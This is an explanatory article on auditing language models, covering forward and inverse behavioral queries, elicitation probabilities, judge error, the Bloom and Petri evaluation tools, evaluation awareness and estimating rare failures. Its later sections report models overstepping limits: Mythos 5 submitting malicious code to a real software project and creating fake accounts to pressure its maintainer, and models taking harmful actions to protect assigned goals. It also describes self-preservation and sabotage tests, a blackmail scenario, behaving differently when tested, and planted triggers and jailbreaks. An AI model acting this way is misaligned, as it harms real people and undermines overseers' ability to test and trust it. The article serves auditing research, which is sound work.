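# Forward and inverse behavioral queries in auditing language models

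## The two questions and why one is harder than the other

Auditing a language model means finding out how it behaves, usually so that its developer can correct harmful or unwanted behavior before many people encounter it. The model being audited is called the target model. Suppose the target model is a chatbot that occasionally recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. The auditor can ask it a set of questions about medicines and count the bad replies. This is a forward query, in which the auditor fixes the input, or a distribution of inputs, and asks how the model behaves. In an inverse query, the auditor fixes the behavior and asks which inputs produce it. Here, that would mean starting from the bad reply and looking for what somebody would have to type to get it.

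You can find out how a chatbot answers a question by asking it, but you can't work out from a reply alone all the questions that would have led to it. Most of the difficulty of auditing comes from this difference.

### Elicitation probability and the forward query

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A response y to an input x grows one token at a time, so its probability is a product:

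p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

The model therefore has no single answer to a question. It has a distribution over answers, and the same question may get a good reply on Monday and a bad one on Tuesday. (An operator can switch the randomness off by always taking the most probable token. Each input then has exactly one response.)

A behavior B is any property of a response that a judge, whether a rule, a person or another model, can mark as present or absent. Write B(y) = 1 if the response shows it and 0 if it does not. The elicitation probability of an input is the chance that one sampled response shows the behavior:

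p(B|x) = Σ p(y|x) B(y), summed over all responses y

The term "elicitation probability" comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025). They point out that a single output shows only whether a behavior occurred, while the probability of the behavior is continuous. They found that many inputs that seem not to work, including jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), produce the harmful output if the model is sampled often enough. One clean reply is therefore weak evidence. An auditor needs about 300 clean replies in a row to conclude with 95% confidence that the elicitation probability of a single input is below 1%.

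In its simplest form the forward query asks for p(B|x) at one input. More often the auditor wants the average over an input distribution p(x), the assumed frequencies of different inputs:

p(B) = Σ p(x) p(B|x), summed over all inputs x

Wu and Hilton (2024) pose the problem this way in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They note that n random samples give a usable estimate only if the probability is larger than roughly 1/n. Far below that, the count is almost always zero, so sampling cannot distinguish a probability of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

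Auditors sometimes need a measure other than the average. Jones and colleagues also consider the highest elicitation probability among n inputs, the fraction of inputs whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the probability that at least one of n inputs produces the behavior. Frequency matters when the behavior is an insult, but a working recipe for a chemical weapon is a serious failure even if the model produces it only once.

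All of these numbers depend on the choice of input distribution. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) uses the term "mechanistic distribution" for one in which every possible input is equally likely. This distribution suits a researcher who wants to predict the model's behavior on any string, but almost all strings are noise that no user would send. A developer deciding whether to release a model cares about the inputs users will actually send, and has to guess what those are from a test set.

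### Three forms of the inverse query

The question "Which inputs produce this behavior?" can mean at least three things, and a method for answering one may not help with the others.

In the existence form of the question, the auditor only needs to know whether the failure can happen, and wants one input with a high p(B|x) as proof. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an optimization problem in which the auditor has a score on responses and a set of allowed prompts, and must find the prompt with the highest expected score. If the behavior is one exact string y, the task is to find the x that maximizes p(y|x).

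The set of allowed prompts matters. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a model to find prompts that produce a target text, and it settled on "repeat after me" followed by the text. That prompt is a correct solution, but the auditor learns almost nothing from it. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, put the restriction on prompts into the score that guides the search. One of their searches looked for a non-toxic prompt that starts with a celebrity's name and that the model completes with something toxic.

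The distribution form asks what the inputs that produce B typically look like. Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle:

p(x|B) = p(x) p(B|x) / p(B)

An input scores high here if people send it often, if it brings the behavior out strongly, or if it does a fair amount of both. Leaving out p(x) changes the results a great deal, as Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) showed in *BayesPrompt* on a task where the true inputs were known. They took a small model tuned to answer trivia questions and tried to recover the questions from 371 answers. A token-by-token search that maximized only the probability of the answer found gibberish strings that often made the answer more likely than the real question did. They argue that this happens because the unrestricted problem is ill-posed. When they sampled from p(x|B) instead, they got readable questions that were only slightly less effective than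 the real ones. For p(x), though, they used the model's own estimate of how plausible a text is as a proxy for what people actually type.

An auditor may prefer a description to a set of samples. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) searches for categories in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." For each category, the method generates many realistic queries, runs them on the target model and averages the scores for bad behavior. The result is closer to p(x|B) than a single odd string would be, but not quite the same, because the score reflects the rate of failures within a category. A narrow category can therefore outscore a broad one that contains more failures in total.

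In the attribution form, the auditor already has an input that produced the behavior and wants to know which part of it was responsible. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalog of over 1,300 patterns of odd model behavior, includes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues do not know whether the topic, the word "utilitarian", or the markup tags around the question caused the switch to Russian. An auditor could find out by making counterfactual edits, that is, changing one part of the prompt at a time and comparing p(B|x) before and after.

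The two questions have no fixed names. Li and colleagues call them the forward and backward problems. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the search for inputs "behavior elicitation" and note that most work on it is limited to a single turn of conversation. Others call it red-teaming, especially when they have an attacker in mind. "Inversion" often means something narrower. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues use it for reconstructing the exact input that produced an existing output, which they describe as a forensic problem that complements auditing. An auditor could usually use a different input that works just as well.

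### Checking an input and finding one

Testing whether an input makes a language model behave in a particular way is quicker than finding such an input, just as a password is quicker to test than to guess. To test a proposed input, the auditor runs the model on it a few hundred times, has a judge mark the responses, and counts how many show the behavior. This takes the same amount of work whether the input came from a clever algorithm or a lucky guess.

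Finding the input is harder because there are too many possible inputs to try one by one. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vᵐ possible inputs of length m. The small models that Wu and Hilton studied have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token inputs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 2 × 10³⁰ years, and real prompts are much longer.

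A good algorithm can search a large space without looking at most of it, but the 2023 auditing paper by Jones, Dragan and colleagues identifies three further obstacles: inputs that produce the behavior are sparse; tokens are discrete, so the search can't move a little in the right direction; and each evaluation requires running a large model. Some of the evidence on how much these obstacles matter in practice is encouraging. *GPT, But Backwards* reports that exact inversion of random inputs between one and ten tokens long gets harder with length, "but not exponentially so", though ten tokens is still very short. Li and colleagues make use of the fact that the forward direction is easier. They run the target model to generate pairs of prompts and responses easily, then train a second model to predict the prompt from the response.

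The distribution form can also require a lot of computation. The obvious way to sample from p(x|B) is to draw inputs and responses at random and keep the ones that show the behavior, which takes 1/p(B) attempts on average for each example kept. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, tested whether other methods could do this with less computation. They kept the task as easy as they could by using a small model, behaviors that a text pattern can recognize, such as a profane word, and a fixed prompt, so that only the responses varied. To have true examples for comparison, they drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts. The methods that used little computation, such as writing a system prompt that asks for the behavior, gave samples that did not match the true distribution, and they stopped improving with more computation. Fine-tuning the model on true examples eventually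 did better, but only after about a million runs of the model, which is the kind of computation these methods were meant to avoid.

However, the forward query is not always easier. When B is so rare that random sampling never finds it, estimating p(B) may require searching for the inputs that produce it, which is also what makes the inverse query hard.

### An example with three kinds of prompt

Users of the chatbot that sometimes recommends a dangerous dose might send it three kinds of prompt. Nearly all are ordinary, a few ask about dosage, and a very few contain a trigger, a particular phrase that almost always causes the behavior, perhaps because somebody planted it in training.

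| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Elicitation probability | Contribution to p(B) | Share of occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.000099 | 34% |
| Dosage question | 0.99% | 0.01 | 0.000099 | 34% |
| Contains the trigger | 0.01% | 0.9 | 0.000090 | 31% |
| All prompts | 100% | | 0.000288 | |

The overall rate is 0.000288, or about one response in 3,500. The three kinds of prompt account for almost equal shares of the bad responses, for quite different reasons.

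A search for the single strongest input returns only the trigger. Finding the trigger is valuable, but a developer who removes it and stops there leaves more than two thirds of the dangerous replies in place, because the search does not report inputs that work one time in a hundred.

A random test has the opposite weakness. Among 10,000 prompts drawn from real use, the auditor should expect about 9,900 ordinary ones, 99 dosage questions and one with the trigger. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no triggered prompt. The auditor has a 94% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and may estimate its rate fairly well without learning that the trigger exists.

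That estimate is also sensitive to changes in use. If more people learn of the trigger and its share of use rises from 0.01% to 1%, the overall rate rises about thirtyfold, even though the model has not changed and the elicitation probability of the triggered prompt is still 0.9. Wu and Hilton say one reason to care about very rare inputs is that a shift in use can make them common, especially when an adversary chooses the shift.

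The auditor's purpose also matters. *BLOOM-WILT*, an automated auditing method, is based on the view that a concrete example is more useful than a probability, since a developer can inspect a transcript to find the cause and then train against it. That seems right for repairing a model, but a probability such as 0.000288 may be more useful for deciding whether to release one.

### Judges

Everything so far takes B(y) as given, but a judge has to decide whether each response shows the behavior, and at scale the judge is usually another language model. Its sensitivity q₁ is the chance that it flags a real occurrence, and its specificity q₀ is the chance that it passes a clean response. If the true rate is θ, the judge reports a rate of q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ), a relationship that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) takes from the statistics of misclassification. When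 the behavior is rare, even a small false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the reported rate. If the chatbot's auditor uses a judge that catches every dangerous dose and wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, the reported rate is 1.03%, about 36 times the true rate, and 97 of every 100 flagged replies are false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring q₀ and q₁ on a set of responses with known labels and solving the equation for θ. Here those measurements must be very precise, because an auditor who puts the specificity at 99.1% when it is really 99.0% still gets 4.5 times the true rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a judge may make different errors on different models, so using one calibration to correct the rates for two models can bias the comparison between them.

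Judge errors affect an inverse query differently, because the search optimizes against the judge and so tends to find its mistakes. When Chowdhury and colleagues searched for prompts that lead a model to recommend self-harm, their first judge counted "applying ice to skin" as a hit, and they needed several rounds of human labeling to fix such errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four published safety judges with 6,642 human labels on the output of jailbreak attacks and found that the judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. False positives accounted for much of the apparent success of some attacks, notably one that samples many replies and keeps the one the judge rates most harmful. The humans labeled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the result applies to confusing cases, which are the kind a search tends to find, and not to replies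 in general.

### Access to the model

An auditor's search options also depend on their access to the model. Black-box access, which ordinary chatbot customers have, is limited to inputs and outputs. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal activity, so the auditor can compute gradients, which estimate how changing a given input token would change the probability of a response. Black-box access is enough for a forward query by sampling, and it can be enough for an inverse query. Chowdhury and colleagues found some of their prompts by generating and testing a large number of them, but they also used a white-box method that evolves prompts toward the behavior. Some services offer intermediate access by returning token probabilities along with the text. The auditor can then compute p(y|x) for a chosen response directly, without sampling until it appears. Some methods, such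 as BLOOM-WILT, require the target model's token probabilities and cannot run on a service that returns only text.

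## Behavioral evaluations: putting the model in chosen situations

Auditors usually answer a forward query with a behavioral evaluation. They name a behavior, write or generate situations in which it might occur, run the target model in each one, have a judge score the responses, and report the share that show the behavior. Choices at each step can change this share.

Suppose the auditor of the medical chatbot wants to know how often it recommends a dangerous dose. The auditor first has to define "dangerous" in a way that a judge can apply consistently, such as any dose above the maximum on the label. The situations could be single questions about ibuprofen, or long conversations with a user who is in pain and says that the normal dose has stopped working. The auditor also has to decide how many times to run each situation, which standing instructions to give the chatbot, and whether a reply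 that names no dose counts as a pass. The measured rate applies to the situations and scoring rules the auditor chose.

### Fixed test sets

An auditor can write the situations once and run every model on them. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2026) is a fixed set of 5,874 scenarios for agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps by calling software tools. The scenarios come with 6,648 tools and cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation (a model spreading copies of itself). Some of the tools stand in for dangerous capabilities that the model lacks, so the auditor can measure what a model would do with such a capability (its "propensity", in their term) separately from what it can do unaided. Sehwag and colleagues also put the models under pressure, for example by making resources scarce or offering more autonomy, and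 found that they then frequently chose the high-risk tools.

A fixed set gives every model the same questions, so a difference between two models' results can't come from the questions. But fixed sets take a lot of research time to write. They also become obsolete, according to *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), because they may leak into the training data of later models or models may become too capable for them. *Bloom* instead has models write a new set of situations whenever an auditor needs one.

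### Bloom

Bloom is an open-source tool that turns a description of a behavior into an evaluation. The auditor writes a "seed", a configuration file that contains the description, any example transcripts, and settings such as which models to use. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes an account of how the behavior might arise and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account.
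2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that could bring the behavior out. Each one specifies the situation, the simulated user, the target model's instructions, the tools available, and an example of what the behavior might look like.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The conversation continues until it reaches a turn limit or the behavior appears.
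4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behavior. Another model then summarizes the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of rollouts that score at least 7. It is an average over all the scenarios that Bloom generated, so it is closer to p(B), with the ideation model supplying the input distribution. Despite the similar name, it differs from the elicitation probability, which describes a single input.

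Gupta and colleagues used Bloom to compare 16 models on four behaviors: delusional sycophancy (going along with a user's delusions), instructed sabotage over a long task, self-preservation, and self-preferential bias (favoring itself when it has to choose between options). They ran three sets of 100 rollouts for each model and behavior, and say the four evaluations took only a few days to design and generate. The elicitation rates mostly varied little between sets. But 100 rollouts is a small sample for rare behaviors. A model that never shows a behavior in 100 independent rollouts could have a true rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence.

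Anthropic had already tested four of its Claude models for self-preferential bias by other means. Bloom ranked them in the same order, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased, although the absolute rates differed. Allowing Claude Sonnet 4 to reason for longer reduced the bias. With more reasoning, the model more often recognized the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than spreading its choices more evenly.

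Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviors, so it is hard to tell whether Bloom's figures are right. Gupta and colleagues therefore tested Bloom on ten models with known quirks, each a version of Claude Sonnet instructed to behave oddly in one way. They hid the instructions from the judge and from the model running the conversation. Bloom distinguished nine of the ten from the ordinary model. It failed on self-promotion because the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a large difference between two models, but weaker evidence that its absolute rates are accurate or that it can detect behaviors subtler than an instructed quirk.

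The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, also agreed fairly well with people. On 40 transcripts, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, and the two agreed most at the top and bottom of the scale. This is reassuring for common behaviors, but 40 transcripts are far too few to estimate the judge's false-alarm rate precisely enough for rare ones.

A larger problem is that the result depends on which models write the questions and run the conversations. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write questions to test for political bias, GPT-5 wrote mostly neutral ones, and Grok 4 wrote more with a Democratic slant than any other model. In another test, they kept the scenarios the same and changed only the model that ran the conversations. One of the quirky models became more and more peppy as a conversation went on. With Opus 4.1 running the conversation, its average score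 was about six points above the ordinary model's, but with GPT-5 the gap was about one point. A low rate can therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the model running the conversation failed to draw out the behavior. Gupta and colleagues advise citing the seed with every Bloom result.

They also ran each scenario five times. Some scenarios produced the behavior nearly every time and others almost never, but those with middling average scores could produce it in one run and not the next. An auditor who runs each scenario once can't tell a reliable failure from an occasional one.

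### Petri, and auditors that adapt

Petri, which Anthropic released shortly before Bloom, gives the auditor model more freedom. The auditor receives a short instruction about what to investigate, then starts a conversation with the target in a simulated environment. It reads each response, decides what to try next, and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, or write the opening words of the target's reply and let the target continue. A judge model then scores the transcript. Gupta and colleagues recommend Petri for discovering a behavior and Bloom for measuring how common it is. They left rollback and prewritten openings out of Bloom so that its conversations would run without steering.

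Both tools combine forward queries with a weak form of inverse search, in which a model starts from a behavior and generates inputs that might produce it. The search is weak because nobody has trained the auditor model against this particular target, so it relies on general knowledge and, in Petri, on information from the conversation.

In the medical chatbot example, the overall rate of dangerous replies was 0.000288, while dosage questions had an elicitation probability of 0.01. An auditor model told to look for dangerous doses would probably ask almost nothing but dosage questions. In 100 conversations it would have a 63% chance of finding at least one dangerous reply, compared with about 3% for 100 prompts drawn from real use. But it would report a rate of around 1%, about 35 times the rate in real use, and it would miss the trigger phrase unless it happened to type it. An elicitation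 rate from Bloom or Petri is useful for comparing models under the same auditor, but it does not predict how often the behavior will occur after release.

### How the form of the test changes the answer

Two tests of the same behavior in the same model can disagree because one is multiple-choice and the other measures what the model does without a list of options. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Alignment Forecasting* while trying to predict, from training data alone, whether the data would make a model misbehave. Their main measure was a multiple-choice test with 200 questions for each kind of misbehavior. Each question had one bad answer among four, and each model answered it 20 times. In one question, a user proposes to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the bad answer congratulates them.

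Chen and colleagues trained models on 1,000 ordinary conversations from a public dataset, after removing suspicious examples in several ways. In all four models they compared, filtering based on their forecasts led to less added misbehavior on the multiple-choice test than no filtering. They then ran Petri on versions of GPT-4.1, one of these models, with 1,500 audits per version and up to 30 turns per audit. On Petri's ten-point scale of concern, the model trained on filtered data averaged 2.91 and the one trained on unfiltered data averaged 2.95, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. In audits of at most ten turns, the model trained on filtered data scored slightly worse, but those runs covered the versions unevenly, and Chen and colleagues concluded only that they showed no benefit.

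They suggest that a short conversation rarely puts enough pressure on a model to bring out a tendency that a multiple-choice question picks up directly, but they did not test this explanation. The two tests may disagree mainly because there was very little difference to find. For GPT-4.1, the filter lowered the multiple-choice measure by only 0.11 percentage points, well under the half a point that they consider too small to matter for behavior.

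Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found much larger effects. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 94 conflicts in which it could achieve its assigned goal only by doing something harmful. They kept the conflicts the same and varied how they presented them.

| How the model met the conflict | Rate of harmful action |
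|---|---|
| One-turn scenario, choose between two labeled options | 37.5% |
| Same scenario, describe the next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Same scenario, call a tool | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful action stated as the only way to keep the goal | 45.3% |
| Same mailbox, relevant messages open, action left for the model to infer | 25.4% |
| Same mailbox, model must also find the messages | 2.8% |

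An auditor who ran only the last version might conclude that the model almost always refuses to do harm. To check this, Jaipersaud and Creager split the rate into two factors:

rate of harmful action = share of runs that reach a decision × share of those decisions that are harmful

In the last version, the model neither took the harmful action nor refused it in 84% of runs. In the remaining 16%, a little over one decision in six was harmful. The share of all runs that ended in harm fell to 2.8% mostly because the model didn't reach the decision, and a more capable agent that reached it more often might well do more harm. When the model had to call a tool, the share of runs that ended in harm rose from 47.8% to 73.8%. Slightly fewer runs reached a decision, but the harmful share of those decisions rose from 52% to 85%.

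These figures come from a single, fairly old model. They are also rough when the percentages are small, because one of the researchers agreed with the judge on only 25 of 30 sampled runs from the last version. The split is useful for any model, because a rate near zero can include several different outcomes. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models frequently refused to engage with the work, which left them fewer chances to sabotage it.

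A quick forced-choice test may still be a reasonable way to choose which situations to study with a simulation that takes more work, even if the test's percentages mean little on their own. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, adding a fictional story to a bare two-option question moved the model toward refusal by a roughly constant amount and mostly preserved the ranking of the conflicts (rank correlation 0.69).

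### Asking a model and watching it

Auditors can also ask a model whether an action would be wrong, but its answer can differ greatly from what it does. This happened in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on a security exercise. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

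During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then continued the run for up to 50 turns, while another model faked every tool result so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 about the same situation.

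After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. An auditor who had only asked questions would have judged the model far more favorably than its actions justified.

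Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and behavior depends partly on how the question is worded. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Evaluation awareness

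A forward evaluation is useful for predicting behavior after release only if the model acts the same way in the test as it would in use. It may not if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. p(B|x) may depend on whether the input looks like a test, just as it depends on the input's topic or language. Running more test situations makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this error, because the added situations are also tests.

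The easiest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and count how often it mentions a test. An auditor can also ask the model afterwards what the situation was for. The two methods can give very different results. In a later set of simulated security exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of its runs. When asked afterwards, it identified the exercise as at least partly an alignment test 45% of the time.

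Both figures are hard to interpret. A model may recognize a test without writing that down, so the first can be too low. The question may prompt the model to connect clues that it had not connected while working, which would make the second too high. The second figure also depends on the model answering honestly.

With white-box access, auditors can check a model's internal activity for signs that it sees the situation as a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did this with two models, one that describes a snapshot of the target's internal activity in words and one that tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description. They generated descriptions of the activity at 50 random tokens in each transcript of Claude Opus 4.6, and flagged the transcript if a grader found such signs in at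 least one of them.

They compared 16 evaluations with transcripts from real use. Among 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, the method flagged two, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of the 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. The model mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on only one evaluation, a scenario in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

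The descriptions sometimes contain false statements about the text the model was reading, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for other evidence that the method tracks awareness. When they adjusted the model's internal activity toward or away from a pattern associated with being tested, the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell as expected. The measure is still better for comparing evaluations than for estimating how aware a model is in absolute terms. The rule of flagging a transcript on one description out of 50 is arbitrary, so a result of 20% doesn't mean that the model believed it was in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail scenario, the method also found less awareness than the model's own writing showed, apparently because the random tokens usually missed the relevant passage.

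A model that recognizes a test may still behave as it would otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) raises this point about Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that signs of awareness were connected to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed those choices. Without the direction and size of the effect, readers can't tell whether the rates of bad behavior in the same audits are too low or too high.

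A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, while a model that believes the people and computers around it are fake may do things it would otherwise avoid. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of suspicion in the later exercises, for which they generated 100 scenarios and ran eight models through them with Petri. The most serious outcome was an attempt to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

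| Model | Attempted delivery | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Anthropic's later models did much better than Mythos 5. This might reflect better training, but they also suspected an alignment test much more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also uncertain, because the model usually stated that its tool results were fake and might have been more careful on the real internet.

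The two models with zeros in the table also gave different reasons for stopping short of an attack. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that attacking would be harmful or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's zero may therefore reflect limited hacking skill more than restraint. Similarly, the 2.8% in Jaipersaud and Creager's mailbox came mostly from runs that never reached a decision.

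### More realistic tests

One response to evaluation awareness is to make the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations this way. For example, a formal chemistry question with four lettered options became a casual message from someone who wanted help identifying a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured awareness was lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

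Rewording works less well for agents, because an agent can investigate its surroundings. In one of the simulated security exercises, Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was mathematically valid. A valid certificate is very hard to fake for a model that is inventing the tool results. Real systems would pass this check, but the July incident happened when a model was given real internet access. Auditors of dangerous behavior often have to give up some realism to keep the test safe. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests of this behavior that the institute ran entirely in simulation before the model's release.

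Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model said its surroundings were fake. In July, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated, so a model that believes its surroundings are fake may be wrong. The researchers' replays also suggest that this belief can be convenient for the model. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be part of the exercise because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found, in any of the models, favored the conclusion that the target was simulated.

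Auditors can also start from inputs that real users have sent. These inputs carry fewer signs of a test, and they replace the auditor's guess about p(x) with a sample from it. Chen and colleagues suggest simulated deployment as one way to get better labels than their multiple-choice questions provide. But a recorded conversation contains the user's replies to an older model, so once the new model answers differently, the user's next message has to be invented. Old conversations also can't represent uses that only the new model makes possible, and an agent's files and tools still need to be simulated. Finding rare failures would still take a very large sample.

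## Estimating behaviors too rare to appear in a test

A clean test, in which the behavior never occurs, is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the auditor can't rule out at 95% confidence (logarithms in this section are natural):

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −log(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

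An auditor who sees no dangerous dose in 10,000 runs of the medical chatbot can conclude only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. The chatbot's actual rate is 0.000288, just under that limit, and about 6% of such tests would find no dangerous dose.

Published evaluations are often too small to establish very low failure rates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite one that found no misgrading by a version of OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one in 930. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that a near-perfect benchmark score can hide the difference between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability, or between 1,000 failures and 10 in a million uses. An auditor needs 3,000 clean trials to establish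 99.9% reliability and 300,000 to establish 99.999%.

Measuring a low rate takes even more runs than bounding it. The relative error of a count of k failures is about 1/√k, so an auditor who wants to estimate the rate to within 10% needs to observe about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million behavior, that takes about 100 million runs.

### Rare inputs and rare responses

A behavior can be rare because few inputs cause it, or because the inputs that can cause it seldom do. Both are true of the medical chatbot. Its trigger phrase usually leads to a dangerous dose but rarely appears in prompts, and ordinary prompts, which are common, seldom lead to one.

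Most safety tests take only one response to each prompt, or a few, so they reveal little about rare responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much such tests miss. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without any jailbreak. They took one response to each request with the randomness switched off, then sampled 10,000 responses to each.

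| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Looking for one harmful response in 10,000 requires a very accurate judge. With 10,000 responses per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even if the model were perfectly safe. The judge in this experiment is probably more accurate, since it flagged nothing on 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. But its errors could still account for part of the increase in every row.

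### Extrapolating from the worst inputs in a test

Jones and colleagues use the elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a much larger set of inputs. This works even if the behavior never occurred in the test, as long as the auditor can compute or estimate the probabilities. They first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. Write S(ψ) for the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima, shows that the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family, for which

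S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(ψ − μ)/β)) ≈ exp(−(ψ − μ)/β) when ψ is large

The constants μ and β set the position and spread of the distribution. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a = −1/β and b = μ/β. The auditor fits this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one input in n exceeds, the auditor sets S to 1/n, solves for ψ and converts the result back to a probability:

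ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

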